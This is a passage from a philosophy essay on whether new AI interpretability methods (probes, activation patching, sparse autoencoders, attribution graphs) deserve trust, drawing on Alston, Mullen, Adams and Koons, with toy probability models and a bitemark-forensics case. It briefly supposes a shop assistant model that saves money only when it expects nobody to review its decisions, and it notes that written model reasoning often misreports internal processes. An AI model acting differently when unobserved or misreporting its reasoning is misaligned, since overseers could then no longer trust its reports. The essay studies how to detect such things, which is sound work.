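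Another objection is that a world without error may not show anything about ours. If Alston's claim were that rationality by its nature requires social establishment, a single possible exception would refute it. But his stated reasons for withholding credence from new practices were partly factual and partly practical. He thought that practices tend not to survive unless they work, and that making new ones prove themselves is more efficient. A policy based on these reasons could be right for us and pointless in Epistopia. Mullen replies that this treats the standing of new practices as something we can decide, whereas the Epistopians show that all believers simply have this standing, whatever policy would be convenient.

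The Epistopians do not quite show that merely forming a belief is enough, because they have more than an absence of failures. As far as they can tell, every new way of forming beliefs that anyone has tried has worked perfectly. This gives them excellent inductive evidence for trusting the next one, and though the evidence is circular, they have no other kind. To test the claim, we would have to imagine people with no history, on the first day that any of them believed anything. It is much less obvious that these people should trust a technique one of them had just thought of.

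The Epistopian philosopher also says that people are firmly committed to the mechanisms they find themselves with and could abandon them only with extreme difficulty. This is true of perception, and perhaps of a belief that just comes to somebody, but not of a technique that someone took up last week. She could stop using the technique, or keep using it without believing the results, so she has a rational alternative to believing them even if she has no particular reason to doubt the technique. An interpretability method is much closer to such a technique than to perception.

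The thought experiment does support the more modest conclusion that being unestablished counts against a practice because of what we have learned about unestablished practices. Whether it should count heavily against a particular method is then a factual question, and the answer may differ between kinds of method.

### Youth as a defeater

Mullen's claim that idiosyncratic practices usually fail is plausible, though he offers no figures. It concerns practices that belong to one person or a small group, and some of those are old; the gambler may have been reading roulette wheels for forty years. A three-year-old technique with several hundred users is new but not idiosyncratic in this sense, so anyone who counts its newness against it needs a separate argument.

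The technique's youth is a defeater only in combination with a record of failure among young methods. If similar techniques have often turned out to be faulty, that is evidence that this one is faulty too. Without such a record, youth means only that there has been too little time for faults to show. We then lack evidence in the technique's favour, which by the reasoning of the 1982 paper is not evidence against it. Lack of time does make a defeater based on past failures harder to remove, since there have been few opportunities to show that the technique differs from the ones that failed.

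The strength of the defeater depends on which other methods we compare it with. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 3 out of 10 earlier techniques for labelling features proved accurate. With nothing else to go on, one might give the new technique a probability of 0.3 of being accurate, or odds of 3 to 7. It now passes a test that accurate techniques pass 90 per cent of the time and inaccurate ones 30 per cent of the time. This multiplies the odds by

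0.9 / 0.3 = 3,

which gives 9 to 7, or a probability of about 0.56. A second, independent test of the same quality would raise it to about 0.79. But suppose we had compared the technique with new laboratory methods in general, of which 7 out of 10 proved accurate. Then we would have started at 7 to 3, and a single test would have taken us to about 0.88. In this example, choosing the more favourable comparison helps the technique more than passing a second test does.

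The defeater also depends on what a person knows. Alston observed in 1982 that someone who cannot realise that a practice is unreliable may be justified in engaging in it, in the sense that they have violated no intellectual obligation, while a better-informed person is not. The people who know a field best may therefore be the least entitled to take its new methods on trust, since a specialist who has read about six failed labelling techniques has good reason to distrust a new one, while a student who has never heard of any may not.

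In a footnote, Mullen suggests that a lack of social establishment can be defeated, like any other defeater. Good test results would help defeat it, as would evidence that the technique differs from its predecessors in relevant ways. Suppose the earlier techniques failed because people labeled each feature after looking only at the passages where it was most active, and users of the new technique also check the labels against passages where the feature is weakly active. This difference weakens the inference from the earlier failures to the new technique, though it does not show that the new labels are correct.

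The footnote is hard to reconcile with Mullen's main text, which says that a person is rational in holding a belief without qualification only if it comes from a socially established practice. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody could rationally hold beliefs from a three-year-old method without qualification for decades, however well the method did in tests. The footnote's view is more sensible, and Mullen needs it for his own example of Jane, whose society has no history of forming beliefs about God, and to whom God reveals himself. On Alston's 1991 account, Jane cannot be even prima facie rational in believing what she has learned, whereas on Mullen's she has initial standing that she might be able to keep. Mullen admits that he does not know how to solve this problem, but he suspects that the solution lies in defeating the defeater.

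### What critics owe a new method before the evidence arrives

Alston's 1991 answer and Mullen's mostly lead to the same advice. If the shop's manager has to decide tomorrow whether to rely on the label, Alston and Mullen would both tell her to wait for evidence that the technique works. Alston himself thought the difference was small. In a passage Mullen quotes, he grants that "we will almost always have something against idiosyncratic practices", and that admitting them all as prima facie acceptable would then do no harm.

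Alston's and Mullen's views differ when a colleague dismisses the researcher's conclusion because her technique is new. On Alston's view, he need not add anything, because the technique had no credit to lose. On Mullen's view, it had a little, and he needs a reason to take it away. He can say that new techniques usually fail, but that is a factual claim she can dispute. She can ask which techniques he has in mind, and whether hers could have failed in the same way. She also has less to prove than Alston would require, because she has to answer the case against her technique rather than make a case for it.

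One good test would often satisfy both requirements. They lead to different conclusions about a method with no predecessors, which has no record of failure to count against it. Mullen's account would allow the researcher to believe the method's results until something went wrong, while Alston's would still require proof. Alston seems right about this case, at least when the method is optional. The researcher loses little by treating the results as hypotheses for a few months, and otherwise she would have to believe the results of any sufficiently original technique.

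### Relying on what seems right

Adams would also want to know about the researcher herself, because "it is practitioners, not practices, that form and hold beliefs". When he defends a position in an ethical dispute, he relies on moral sensibilities and habits of judgement that he and his society have formed, so it would be misleading to say only that he relies on the practice of ethics. He thinks it can be rational to rely on these sensibilities and habits even when other competent people persistently disagree.

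On this view, the same technique can have different standing for different people. A researcher who has used it daily for three years, and to whom its results still seem true, would have some reason to rely on it. Someone who installed it this morning would have much less reason, even if it gave her the same result. The technique would gain standing for a user as it became second nature to her, and would lose it if its results began to seem wrong to her.

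The case for a new method depends mostly on whether its results seem true, because three years of daily use can make a habit hard to break, but a gambler's habit is just as hard to break. Alston's objection that what feels right is too often false is especially strong where a method can produce plausible but false explanations. Suppose correct explanations seem right to the researcher 95 per cent of the time and false ones 80 per cent of the time. If she began with even odds, an explanation's seeming right should raise her confidence in it only from 50 to about 54 per cent.

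With the same figures, she would learn more from an explanation that seemed *wrong*, because her confidence should then fall to 20 per cent. But this assumes that correct explanations nearly always seem right to people. Nobody designed the computations inside a language model, so an accurate description of some of them might look very strange, and a researcher who rejected every strange-looking explanation could discard some of her best results.

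A birdwatcher has learned what looks right from people who have corrected her since childhood and from often getting a closer look at the bird. An interpretability researcher seldom gets an independent answer about what a feature represents. She may have learned what a good label looks like mainly by reading other labels that seemed good to the people who wrote them.

Some people acquire a trained sense that deserves trust. Alston agrees with Adams that people differ greatly in expertise in philosophy, morals and religion, though he thinks they differ little in sense perception, apart from exotic branches such as wine tasting. We can test a wine taster by covering the label, asking her for the vintage and then checking. We could test the researcher similarly by showing her correct and false explanations of a model whose workings are known and counting how often she tells them apart. If she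 did well, her sense that an explanation looked right would be good evidence for her colleagues as well as for her. But they would trust it because of her score, so Adams's answer would lead back to the demand for proof.

Adams's argument is stronger for religion, his main concern. Many religious people regard their faith as a personal quest in which they cannot do well by going against what seems right to them on careful reflection. Interpretability has no comparable purpose. The shop wants to know what its assistant represents, and it does not matter whether the researcher was true to herself in finding out.

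### Starting from present commitments

In 1995 Alston moved towards the view that we can only start from the practices to which we are already committed and revise them from within. This seems to leave more room for new methods. He asks why his appeal to practical rationality should be any better than what he had called a "hang tough" approach, in which people work within the practices they are used to without trying to assess them from outside. When he summarises the new view, he mentions firm commitment but does not mention generations or large segments of the population.

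So a practice's being new is not in itself an objection to it. If the researcher is already firmly committed to the technique, it is part of her starting point, as her reliance on eyesight is, and she needs no proof to keep using it. A colleague who has never used it has a different starting point, and Alston says little about how people should adopt new practices. Presumably the colleague would look for reasons in what he already accepts. This is a little odd, because an early enthusiast can start from a commitment that a more cautious person has to find reasons for. Susan might be able to start from her horoscope in the same way, if she trusted it firmly enough.

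The researcher's commitment does not help her much when she reports to others. In the same article, Alston replies to the philosopher Norman Kretzmann that a practice can give a person justified beliefs even if she isn't justified in thinking the practice reliable. If she had to be, she would also need a justified belief that she had formed her belief about the practice reliably, and so on without end. The researcher's belief about the assistant could therefore be justified before anybody had tested the technique, if the technique was in fact reliable. But Alston accepts that she cannot be justified in thinking that her belief is justified unless she is justified in taking the technique to be reliable. The shop's manager, who doesn't share her commitment, will want to know whether her belief is justified.

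On the 1995 view, a method loses standing when its results conflict with something its users hold more firmly. Suppose the feature for self-serving falsehoods is also active in hundreds of conversations in which the researcher knows that customers are describing their problems truthfully. She has read and counted these conversations, and she trusts her reading and counting more than the label. She should revise the label, and after enough such cases she should give up the technique.

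However, a method can avoid conflict because its users have few other beliefs about the same subject. The technique may label ten thousand features, most of which the researcher had no opinion about. The labels fit her other beliefs, but so would ten thousand different labels. To learn anything from the fit, she has to look for cases where a wrong label would produce a conflict, for example by using a label to predict how the model will reply to a new customer. To make and check such a prediction, she relies on controlled comparison, statistics and her ability to read a reply. She is probably far more committed to these than to the technique, and would give up the technique first if they disagreed.

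## Which practice is being judged: one technique or the science it belongs to

Alston wrote his requirement mainly for practices that nobody can check from outside. The researcher in the parcel case can check her labels with controlled comparisons, statistics and her own reading of the model's replies, all of which are much older than her technique. So her technique may not need Alston's presumption. And if it is a branch of an older science, it may not count as new either.

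### Whether interpretability methods are basic sources

By Alston's 1986 definition, a source is not basic if there is even one good argument for its reliability whose premises come from elsewhere. At least one such argument exists for probes. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to read from its activations which squares held black tiles and which held white ones. The researchers could check the probes against the true position, which they could work out from the rules and the moves. They also altered an activation pattern that the probe read as a black tile on the square e4 so that it read as a white one, and the network then made moves better suited to a board with a white tile there. Their premises came from the rules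 of Othello and the moves the network made, not from a probe's output. They did use the probe to decide what to alter, but that does not make the argument circular. Someone who tests a thermometer in melting ice also uses the thermometer, and her argument is circular only if she relies on its reading to establish that the ice is melting.

We can work out where the tiles are from the rules of Othello, but to conclude that the probe shows what the network *represents*, we also need an account of representation. Chalmers sorts the usual accounts under two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, as certain neurons represent edges because they fire when edges are present. According to the use principle, a state represents something if it drives behaviour directed at that thing. The probe's accuracy on known boards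 is evidence of representation under the information principle, and the changed moves are evidence under the use principle. Chalmers reports that few people think either principle is complete by itself. People accept or reject these principles on philosophical grounds, not because of probe results, so relying on them does not make the argument circular.

Researchers can support the other methods in similar ways, for example by suppressing a feature or by building a known fact into a model. The methods are therefore more like instruments than like eyesight, and their support ultimately depends, through experimental design and statistics, on perception, memory and reasoning. Alston argued that such a chain of support cannot be long because humans have a limited variety of sources. The chain either reaches a basic source or returns to one already used, forming what he calls a "slightly larger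 epistemic circle".

Interpretability researchers risk arguing in a circle even when they use more than one method. Barez and colleagues explain that one can find cases a feature has missed by comparing it with a probe for the same concept. This is sensible if the probe has independent support. But if a researcher's main evidence for the probe is that it agrees with the feature, she is using each method to justify the other.

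Alston's argument from having no alternative also fails for these methods, because a researcher can say that she does not know what the model represents. Even if she has no other way to find out, she does not have to believe the answer these methods give. Before anybody could date cave paintings, people could say that they didn't know how old the paintings were.

So Alston's main reason for trusting established practices without proof does not apply to interpretability methods in general. It would not apply even if they were two hundred years old, because by then we could look at their test results. It is also fair to demand evidence for them now, since their users can often provide it without arguing in a circle.

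### Claims that nobody can check independently

This answer depends on independent access to the facts, which we lack for some claims. Chalmers points out that to train a probe, one must already know the truth about the training cases. That is possible for Othello and other artificial settings, but much harder in realistic ones. He adds that it is not obvious how to extend probing from belief-like states to goals without independent information about goals.

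In the parcel case, the courier's record is good evidence that the customer is lying. Suppose the shop's manager also wants to know whether the assistant *intends* to save the shop money, regardless of what the customer deserves. To train a probe for this, the researcher would need thousands of conversations labelled with the assistant's intentions, and there is no record of those comparable to the courier's.

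The researcher could try to infer the assistant's intentions from its behaviour. Chalmers describes a common principle for doing this, which is roughly that a system desires something when it acts in a way that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. But to use this principle, she has to know what the assistant believes. It might have refused the refund because it believed the customer was lying and aimed to pay only honest claims, or because it believed the customer was honest and aimed to save money. More conversations would narrow the possibilities, since an assistant that readily refunds other customers is probably not just saving money. It might, however, aim to save money only when it expects nobody to review the decision. To test for that, the researcher would have to know what it expects, which is another belief.

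Asking the assistant would not settle the matter either, because, as Chalmers notes, the reasoning a model writes out often does not accurately reflect its internal processes. The researcher could turn to features or attribution graphs, but these are other methods whose reliability about intentions is just as much in doubt.

Reading a model's intentions from its activations might therefore be a basic source, at least for intentions that don't affect any behaviour we can observe. But it would still lack the presumption that perception has, because it is neither established nor difficult to give up. If it is basic, it also cannot meet Alston's 1991 demand for proof. The researcher can look for indirect evidence, for example by training another model to have a particular goal and checking whether the method finds it, but this helps only if any goals the assistant has resemble the planted one.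 Until she has such evidence, she should tell the manager that she doesn't know.

This limitation applies to particular claims, not to a whole method. For example, the same kind of probe may be easy to check when used to read an Othello board but impossible to check when used to read an intention.

### Wide and narrow descriptions

Alston lists three ways to describe what someone does when she sees a tree and believes that there is a tree in front of her: she forms a belief about a tree because it looks to her as if there is one, she forms a belief about a nearby tree on the basis of sensory experience, or she forms a belief about her immediate surroundings on that basis. Each description places her belief in a different class, and the classes may differ in reliability. Alston called the choice between them a "thorny question" and left it open, because the circularity he was discussing arises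 however widely or narrowly we describe the source.

When we assess a new method, we have to specify which practice we are judging, because a method's age depends on how widely we describe it. Suppose our researcher used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to reach her belief that the model represents the customer as lying. She used one particular SAE, which a colleague trained last month. She was also applying SAEs to language models, which researchers have done since 2023, and using sparse coding, which goes back to the 1990s. More broadly, she was doing experimental science, which is centuries old. All four descriptions are correct, but the widest makes her practice one of the best established there is, while the narrowest makes it only a month old.

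Whether a source is basic also depends on how broadly we define it. If the source is probing, a patching experiment can provide independent evidence that it is reliable. If the source is reading the internals of models by any method, patching is part of that source and can't provide independent evidence for it. Similarly, touch can provide independent evidence for sight, but not for perception as a whole, because touch is part of perception.

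### Where the four methods come from

The simple probe described earlier is an ordinary logistic regression, which statisticians used for decades before anyone applied it to a language model's activations. Barez and colleagues mention that as early as 1991, Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary, to follow the internal states of a small network as it read sentences word by word. The studies that made probing popular began in 2015 and tested whether a classifier could recover properties such as grammatical category or sentence length from activations.

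Activation patching is closely related to causal mediation analysis, which statisticians and social scientists developed in the last century to estimate how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, they might estimate how much of a training scheme's effect on wages is due to the certificates it awards. According to Chalmers, perhaps the best-known use of patching on a language model is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues. They gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for the tower's name until the model no longer gave that answer, and restored the original activations at one place after another to see where this brought "Paris" back. Certain activations in a middle layer mattered most, apart from those in the last layer, where one would expect an effect.

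SAEs have the clearest links to earlier research. By the early 1990s some neuroscientists had suggested that brains represent information with only a few units active at a time. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field decomposed natural images this way and found that the resulting patterns were surprisingly similar to the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Meanwhile engineers were learning to represent signals as sums of a few elements from a large set, which they called a dictionary. Barez and colleagues say that SAEs build directly on this work.

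The attribution graphs described earlier date from 2025 and are the newest of the four. Barez and colleagues say that recent work on tracing a model's computations resembles studies from the 1990s that extracted simple rule-following machines, called finite state automata, from small neural networks. This resemblance doesn't show that the newer work developed from the older, and the success of the older technique would tell us little about a newer one that works differently. Attribution graphs build more directly on transcoders, sparse networks that each imitate one part of a model's layer. Researchers introduced transcoders for this kind of analysis in 2024, only about a year before attribution graphs.

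Even a method that clearly descends from an established practice may lack standing. The columnist whom Susan trusts may take the positions of the planets from excellent astronomical tables. Astronomers have tested those tables for centuries, but nobody has shown that the planets' positions predict whether a colleague will propose. To know what a new method inherits, we have to divide it into steps and ask which of them the older practice tested.

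### One SAE claim, step by step

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering, whether of an engine or a neural network, into three steps: breaking the system into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. The researcher follows a similar sequence to reach her belief about the customer. She fits a sparse code to the model's activations, labels one of its directions "someone tells a falsehood to gain an advantage", and infers that the model uses this concept in composing its reply.

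**Fitting the code.** This is the step that the older practice covers best. Suppose that a model's activations really do arise from a sparse combination of features,

h = D\*z\* + ε,

where the columns of D\* are the true feature directions, z\* is a list of strengths that are mostly zero, and ε is a small error. Earlier work on sparse coding showed that an algorithm can recover D\* and z\* under suitable conditions, apart from the order and scale of the features. Barez and colleagues say that this work gives "fair confidence" that the method can recover such a structure if the structure is there. But one of the conditions is that the directions must not overlap too much, and they think that a lot of overlap is probably unavoidable in language models.

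Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the direction (1, 0) stands for "the customer says something false", (0, 1) for "the conversation includes a document", and roughly (0.71, 0.71) for "a document contradicts the customer". The activation (1, 1) could be the sum of the first two directions, each with strength 1, or the third alone with strength about 1.41. The standard SAE penalty is λ times the total strength, so it is 2λ for the pair and about 1.41λ for the single direction. Training therefore favours the single direction, even if the model had combined the other two.

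Real dictionaries are far more crowded than this. Chalmers describes one with 34 million features for activations of roughly 10,000 numbers, although a 10,000-dimensional space has room for only 10,000 directions at right angles to one another. SAEs also find the code differently from most older methods, which searched for the best code for each signal separately. That search would take too long for a language model, so an SAE estimates each code in a single pass.

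The researcher may therefore rely on the older practice for the belief that a sum of a few directions approximates the activation, and she can measure how good the approximation is. But the older practice does not support the further belief that the model itself uses these directions. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this would also require the model to represent concepts as directions that combine by addition, and they cite evidence that some models do not represent every concept in this way.

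**Labelling a direction.** Sparse coding of images gives her little help with this step. A direction learned from images is itself a small image, so Olshausen and Field could look at it and see, for instance, an edge, but nobody can tell what a direction in a language model's activations means by looking at it.

Researchers who labelled individual neurons had attempted something more similar, but Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons respond to several kinds of thing. This history is a reason for the researcher to be cautious, since a method can inherit defeaters as well as standing. SAEs were partly a response to the problem of neurons with mixed responses, though it has not entirely gone away. In a 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature responded especially strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, but Chalmers notes that other bridges can activate it too. He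 adds that just under half of the features in the study's largest dictionary seemed interpretable, and that Claude itself did the interpreting.

To infer that the model uses the concept, the researcher can draw on the much older practice of controlled experiment. Barez and colleagues recommend asking whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's replies, whether activating the feature alone produces the corresponding behaviour, and whether its effects are limited to that concept. The researcher is better placed than most experimenters to answer these questions, because she can run the same model twice on the same conversation and change only one thing, whereas a doctor can't give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment.

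If the assistant grants the refund once the researcher suppresses the feature, she has strong evidence that the feature affects this reply. But she wanted to know whether the model uses the concept of lying, which also requires the feature's label to be right. Even a correct label might not describe a concept. Chalmers discusses a feature that is active when a model is being sycophantic, and points out that something can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy. Likewise, the researcher may have found a tendency to refuse suspicious requests rather than a thought about the customer's honesty.

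To see how much difference the old and well-tested parts make, suppose that the code is sound with probability 0.95. If it is, the label is right with probability 0.7, and if both are, the inference to use is right with probability 0.8. The chance that all three hold is then

0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.53.

These numbers are invented, but they show how little the age of sparse coding can add to the total. Even if its long history made the researcher certain that the code was sound, the total would rise only to 0.56, and she would gain more by testing the label.

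A new method therefore inherits standing from an older practice only for the steps that the older practice has already tested on similar objects. The older practice must have carried out the same step where mistakes would have been noticed, and the new objects must resemble the old ones in the ways that affect whether the step works.

Under this rule, a researcher who uses probes can rely on long experience with classifiers to support the belief that she can recover her labels from activations in conversations like those she tested, but not the belief that the model represents what the labels describe.

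Patching inherits more because it is an experiment, but only for the effects that researchers have tested. Chalmers describes how researchers later adjusted the middle layer from the Eiffel Tower study so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The altered model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see it, but did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower's name. The experiments support the belief that the layer affects certain answers about the tower, but not the belief that researchers had found a general record of its location.

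Attribution graphs gain the least support from established practices. The arithmetic of adding up influences is old and reliable, but researchers apply it to a replacement model and must show each time that the original model works the same way.

### Whether the choice of width is arbitrary

Someone could object that this rule faces the same problem, because we can also describe steps and objects broadly or narrowly. A defender of SAEs could call photographs and activations similar because a computer stores both as long lists of numbers. A critic could call any two language models different because no two have the same weights.

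But not every similarity matters. If a ladder has held a man weighing 100 kilograms, we have good reason to think it will hold another man of the same weight, even if his hair is a different colour. Which similarities matter depends on how the ladder works, not on how we describe the case. For sparse coding, they include how few features are active at once and how much the features' directions overlap. It may be hard to tell whether a language model meets these conditions, since a researcher can measure the overlap between the directions her SAE found but not between the model's own. If nobody knows whether the objects share the relevant similarities, the method does not yet inherit standing for that step.

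Alston holds that people who test beliefs differently take part in different practices, which also supports dividing a method into steps. An engineer who compresses photographs and a researcher who trains SAEs both compare the rebuilt signal with the original, so to that extent they share a practice. But the engineer has no test for whether "someone tells a falsehood to gain an advantage" is the right label for a direction. We therefore don't have to assign the researcher's whole belief to a single practice, broad or narrow, because its parts belong to practices of different ages.

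A defender might argue that science in general is reliable and that interpretability is part of science. But Adams agrees with Alston that our practices are closely connected without reducing to a single overarching one, so "science" probably does not name one practice with one degree of reliability. A footnote in Alston's 1986 paper suggests another difficulty. Alston considers someone who says that in trusting her eyes about a typewriter she assumes only that sight is reliable about such things, not that perception in general is. He grants this, but replies that an adequate inductive argument for perception in general would have to cover all the senses and every kind of thing we perceive. Likewise, an argument for the reliability of science in general would need a good sample of labelled features among its evidence if it were meant to cover the labelling of features. The defender would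 then have to find out how often such labels are right, which she hoped to avoid by appealing to science in general.

The critic's narrow description is no more satisfactory. If every newly trained SAE counted as a new practice, so would every newly made thermometer. We trust a new thermometer because its makers have tested others of the same design in the relevant conditions, and tests of earlier SAEs can give us reason to trust a new one in the same way.

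But it may inherit less than its users expect. Barez and colleagues note that most of the evidence comparing types of SAE comes from two model families, Llama and Gemma, and that nobody has established how far it applies to others. The training text can matter too. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the kind of general text used to train language models usually lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had them. If our researcher used an SAE trained on general text to study why a shop's assistant refused a refund, she could not simply appeal to the success of SAEs trained on chats.

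## How much evidence long use provides

A new method can inherit standing from an older practice only if the older practice has earned that standing. Alston took a practice's survival over generations as a sign that it has. Whether he is right depends on whether people would have noticed an unreliable practice's mistakes and given it up.

### Survival under testing

In *Conservatism, Basic Beliefs, and the Diachronic and Social Nature of Epistemic Justification*, Koons (2006) defends a theory on which some beliefs are justified by their history alone. He calls a belief "basic" if it is so fundamental that people find it difficult or impossible to give reasons for it, whereas Alston applied the word to sources. One of Koons's examples is the belief that demons do not interfere with scientific experiments. A chemist relies on this belief whenever she reads a thermometer, but she would probably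 not know how to defend it. Koons thinks she is entitled to it because generations of researchers have worked on that assumption without having to give it up. Her entitlement depends on this history having happened, but not on her knowing about it.

The belief must also have been open to revision throughout. If people declare a belief unrevisable, they protect it from evidence that might have counted against it, and Koons holds that it then soon ceases to be justified, even if everybody goes on believing it. But a belief can be open to revision without ever having been revised. People have had centuries to find a compelling reason to reject the laws of logic, and so far they have not found one. They did eventually abandon the belief that the earth is at the centre of the universe. A thousand years ago people rejected any cosmological theory that conflicted with it, but by the 1920s, when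 Edwin Hubble observed galaxies receding from the earth in every direction, no scientist even suggested that the earth might be at the centre.

A belief that is open to revision might survive only because nothing ever tested it. Koons adds that survival helps justify a belief only if the belief has "survived constant testing", mainly by new observations. He considers a community whose members have believed in goblins for many generations. If they have long treated the belief as beyond question, its age does nothing to justify it. But if they have revised their beliefs responsibly and still believe in goblins, he accepts that they are justified, although they are wrong. He thinks our predecessors were in the same position when they believed in phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to give off.

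Koons's theory also differs from Mullen's on people with no history. Koons imagines the Ruritanians, a community that suddenly comes into existence with a complete set of beliefs about the world. He grants that they are not to blame for their beliefs. But if an unintelligent process gave them those beliefs, there is no particular reason to expect any of them to be true, so he denies that the Ruritanians are justified in the stronger, objective sense. On his view, the initial standing that Mullen grants every believer would amount only to freedom from blame, which doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the belief is true.

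None of this entitles us to trust a method just because it is old. Koons limits his theory to basic beliefs and says that an ordinary belief, such as that Pelé led Brazil to three World Cup victories, needs support from memory, authority or something similar. The belief that a model represents a customer as lying is also ordinary, since a researcher can give reasons for it and her colleagues can dispute them. But Koons's explanation of why survival counts in a belief's favor also applies to methods, and a simple calculation shows how much it matters.

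### A model of survival

Suppose that people abandon unreliable practices at a constant rate of u a year and reliable ones at a rate of r. After T years, the proportions still in use are exp(−uT) and exp(−rT). Learning that a practice has survived for T years therefore multiplies the odds that it is reliable by

exp(−rT) / exp(−uT) = exp((u − r)T).

The following figures are invented. Imagine 1,000 new practices, of which 200 are reliable, so each starts with a 20 per cent chance of being reliable. This low figure fits Mullen's view that most idiosyncratic practices fail. Let u be 0.05 and r be 0.01. After a hundred years, about 74 reliable practices and 5 unreliable ones are still in use, so a practice that has lasted that long has about a 93 per cent chance of being reliable. After three years, about 194 reliable and 689 unreliable practices remain, and the chance has risen only to 22 per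 cent. With these rates, Alston would be right to trust old practices and to ask for proof that new ones are reliable.

If people find out much faster which practices work, so that u is 0.5 and r is 0.1, a practice that survives three years has about a 45 per cent chance of being reliable. One that survives ten years has a 93 per cent chance, the same as after a century at the slower rates, because (u − r)T is 4 in both cases. A decade of survival in a young field could therefore, in principle, provide as much evidence as a century did in an older, slower one.

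But quick turnover of methods does not necessarily mean that a field is finding out which ones work. Researchers may drop a method because a newer one has come out, or because the student who maintained the software has left. If they drop reliable and unreliable methods equally often for such reasons, this adds the same amount to u and r, which cancels out. With u at 0.5 and r at 0.45, researchers would abandon many methods, yet surviving three years would raise a method's chance of being reliable only to about 23 per cent.

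When u equals r, a practice's survival is no evidence of whether it is reliable. This could happen because nobody can tell whether the practice works, or because people keep it for some other reason. Turri suspected, for example, that people keep beliefs that make them feel good. If people dropped reliable practices faster than unreliable ones, perhaps because they disliked what they learned from the reliable ones, survival would be evidence against a practice's reliability.

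We seldom know these rates, and not knowing them can greatly weaken the evidence that survival provides. Suppose it is equally likely that people dropped unreliable practices at a rate of 0.05 a year and that they dropped them at 0.01, the same rate as reliable ones. Over a century, about 37 per cent of reliable practices would survive, and an unreliable practice would have about a 19 per cent chance of surviving, averaged over the two cases. Survival would then only about double the odds that a practice was reliable, raising the probability from 20 to 33 per cent, instead of to 93 per cent as it would if we knew the rate was 0.05. Another thousand years of survival would not raise it above one in three, because an unreliable practice that nobody was testing would be as likely to last that long as a reliable one. To learn more from a practice's age, we would have to find out how people tested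 it.

### Counting tests instead of years

If we know about the tests, we can count them directly. Take again a test that reliable methods pass 90 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 30 per cent, so that each pass multiplies the odds by 3. A method that starts at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and passes four independent tests has odds of

(3 × 3 × 3 × 3) to 4, or 81 to 4,

which is a probability of about 95 per cent. The tests are independent if, once we know whether the method is reliable, learning that it passed one of them gives us no further reason to expect it to pass another.

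If the four tests effectively repeat one test, only one factor of 3 counts, and the probability is about 43 per cent. For example, a researcher might test a probe meant to detect lying on four batches of conversations in which every liar is a customer whose claims conflict with a courier's record. A probe that detected conflicts with records, rather than lying, would pass all four tests. She would learn more by including some liars whom no record contradicts and some honest customers whose records contain a mistake.

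We can also convert years into tests. In the slow example, a hundred years of survival multiplied the odds by exp(4), or about 55, which is as much evidence as a little less than four independent tests would provide. A laboratory might complete four tests in a month. The strength of the evidence depends on how many independent chances a method has had to fail, and age matters only because an older method has usually had more of them.

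For a method's record to be good evidence, people also have to hear about its failures. With the same figures, unreliable methods fail 70 per cent of the time and reliable ones 10 per cent, so a failure divides the odds that a method is reliable by 7. A method with four passes and one failure therefore has about a 74 per cent chance of being reliable. If its users explained the failure away or left it out of their article, readers would still put the chance at 95 per cent.

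### The case of bite marks

Forensic dentists sometimes compare a mark on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth and give an opinion on whether the suspect could have made it. The practice would do reasonably well on a checklist drawn from Alston's requirement, since it has lasted for decades and its practitioners have a professional board that has issued guidelines since 1986. It might even have seemed to gain standing from the older part of forensic dentistry, in which dentists routinely identify human remains by comparing a whole set of teeth with dental records.

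Bitemark analysis assumes that the pattern of people's front teeth is unique, that skin records the pattern accurately, and that an examiner can interpret the result. *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022), a draft review of the scientific literature for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that the data did not support any of these assumptions. NIST made only minor updates when it published the final version in 2023.

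The assumption of uniqueness had already failed a test in 1960. The British dentist Ron Fearnhead correctly matched models of people's teeth to the marks they had left in foods such as cheese and apples. But he then found that a model from someone who had bitten none of the food fitted one of the marks "just as perfectly". He concluded that courts should never use bruises in flesh to identify a biter.

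In 1984 other researchers estimated from 397 wax bite records that the teeth of the lower jaw alone could be arranged in about 6 trillion ways. That number is much weaker evidence of uniqueness if some arrangements are far more common than others. According to Sauerwein and colleagues, the 1984 researchers did not consider whether the positions of different teeth might be correlated. A group that repeated the analysis in 2011 found that the positions were unevenly distributed, and that similar sets of teeth were more common among 344 dental casts than the earlier study had suggested. If tooth positions are correlated, multiplying the numbers of possible positions for each tooth exaggerates the evidence, much as counting one test four times would.

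Skin records bite marks poorly. In one study, researchers stamped partial sets of teeth onto the shoulders of 40 volunteers, who held their arms in different positions. In the resulting marks, the width of individual teeth was distorted by up to 54 per cent. Examiners also disagreed about what they were looking at. When 39 of them assessed photographs of 100 injuries, they answered three preliminary questions about each, including whether it was a human bite mark. At least 90 per cent of them gave the same answers for only 8 of the injuries. In a British study, some dentists changed their opinions when they looked at the same injuries again eight weeks later.

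The practice probably survived, despite researchers' calls for better evidence since 1960, because dentists seldom found out when they were wrong. If a jury convicts a suspect partly because of a dentist's opinion, the conviction is not an independent check on that opinion. A judge who admits such testimony because other judges have done so is not testing it either. DNA testing eventually provided a check that did not rely on dental evidence, and Sauerwein and colleagues mention how frequently it has disproved claims about who made a bite mark. In the model's terms, people had for decades been dropping bad opinions little faster than good ones. The review quotes a critic, Bowers, who complained in 2019 of "dependence on group acceptance as a substitute for validity".

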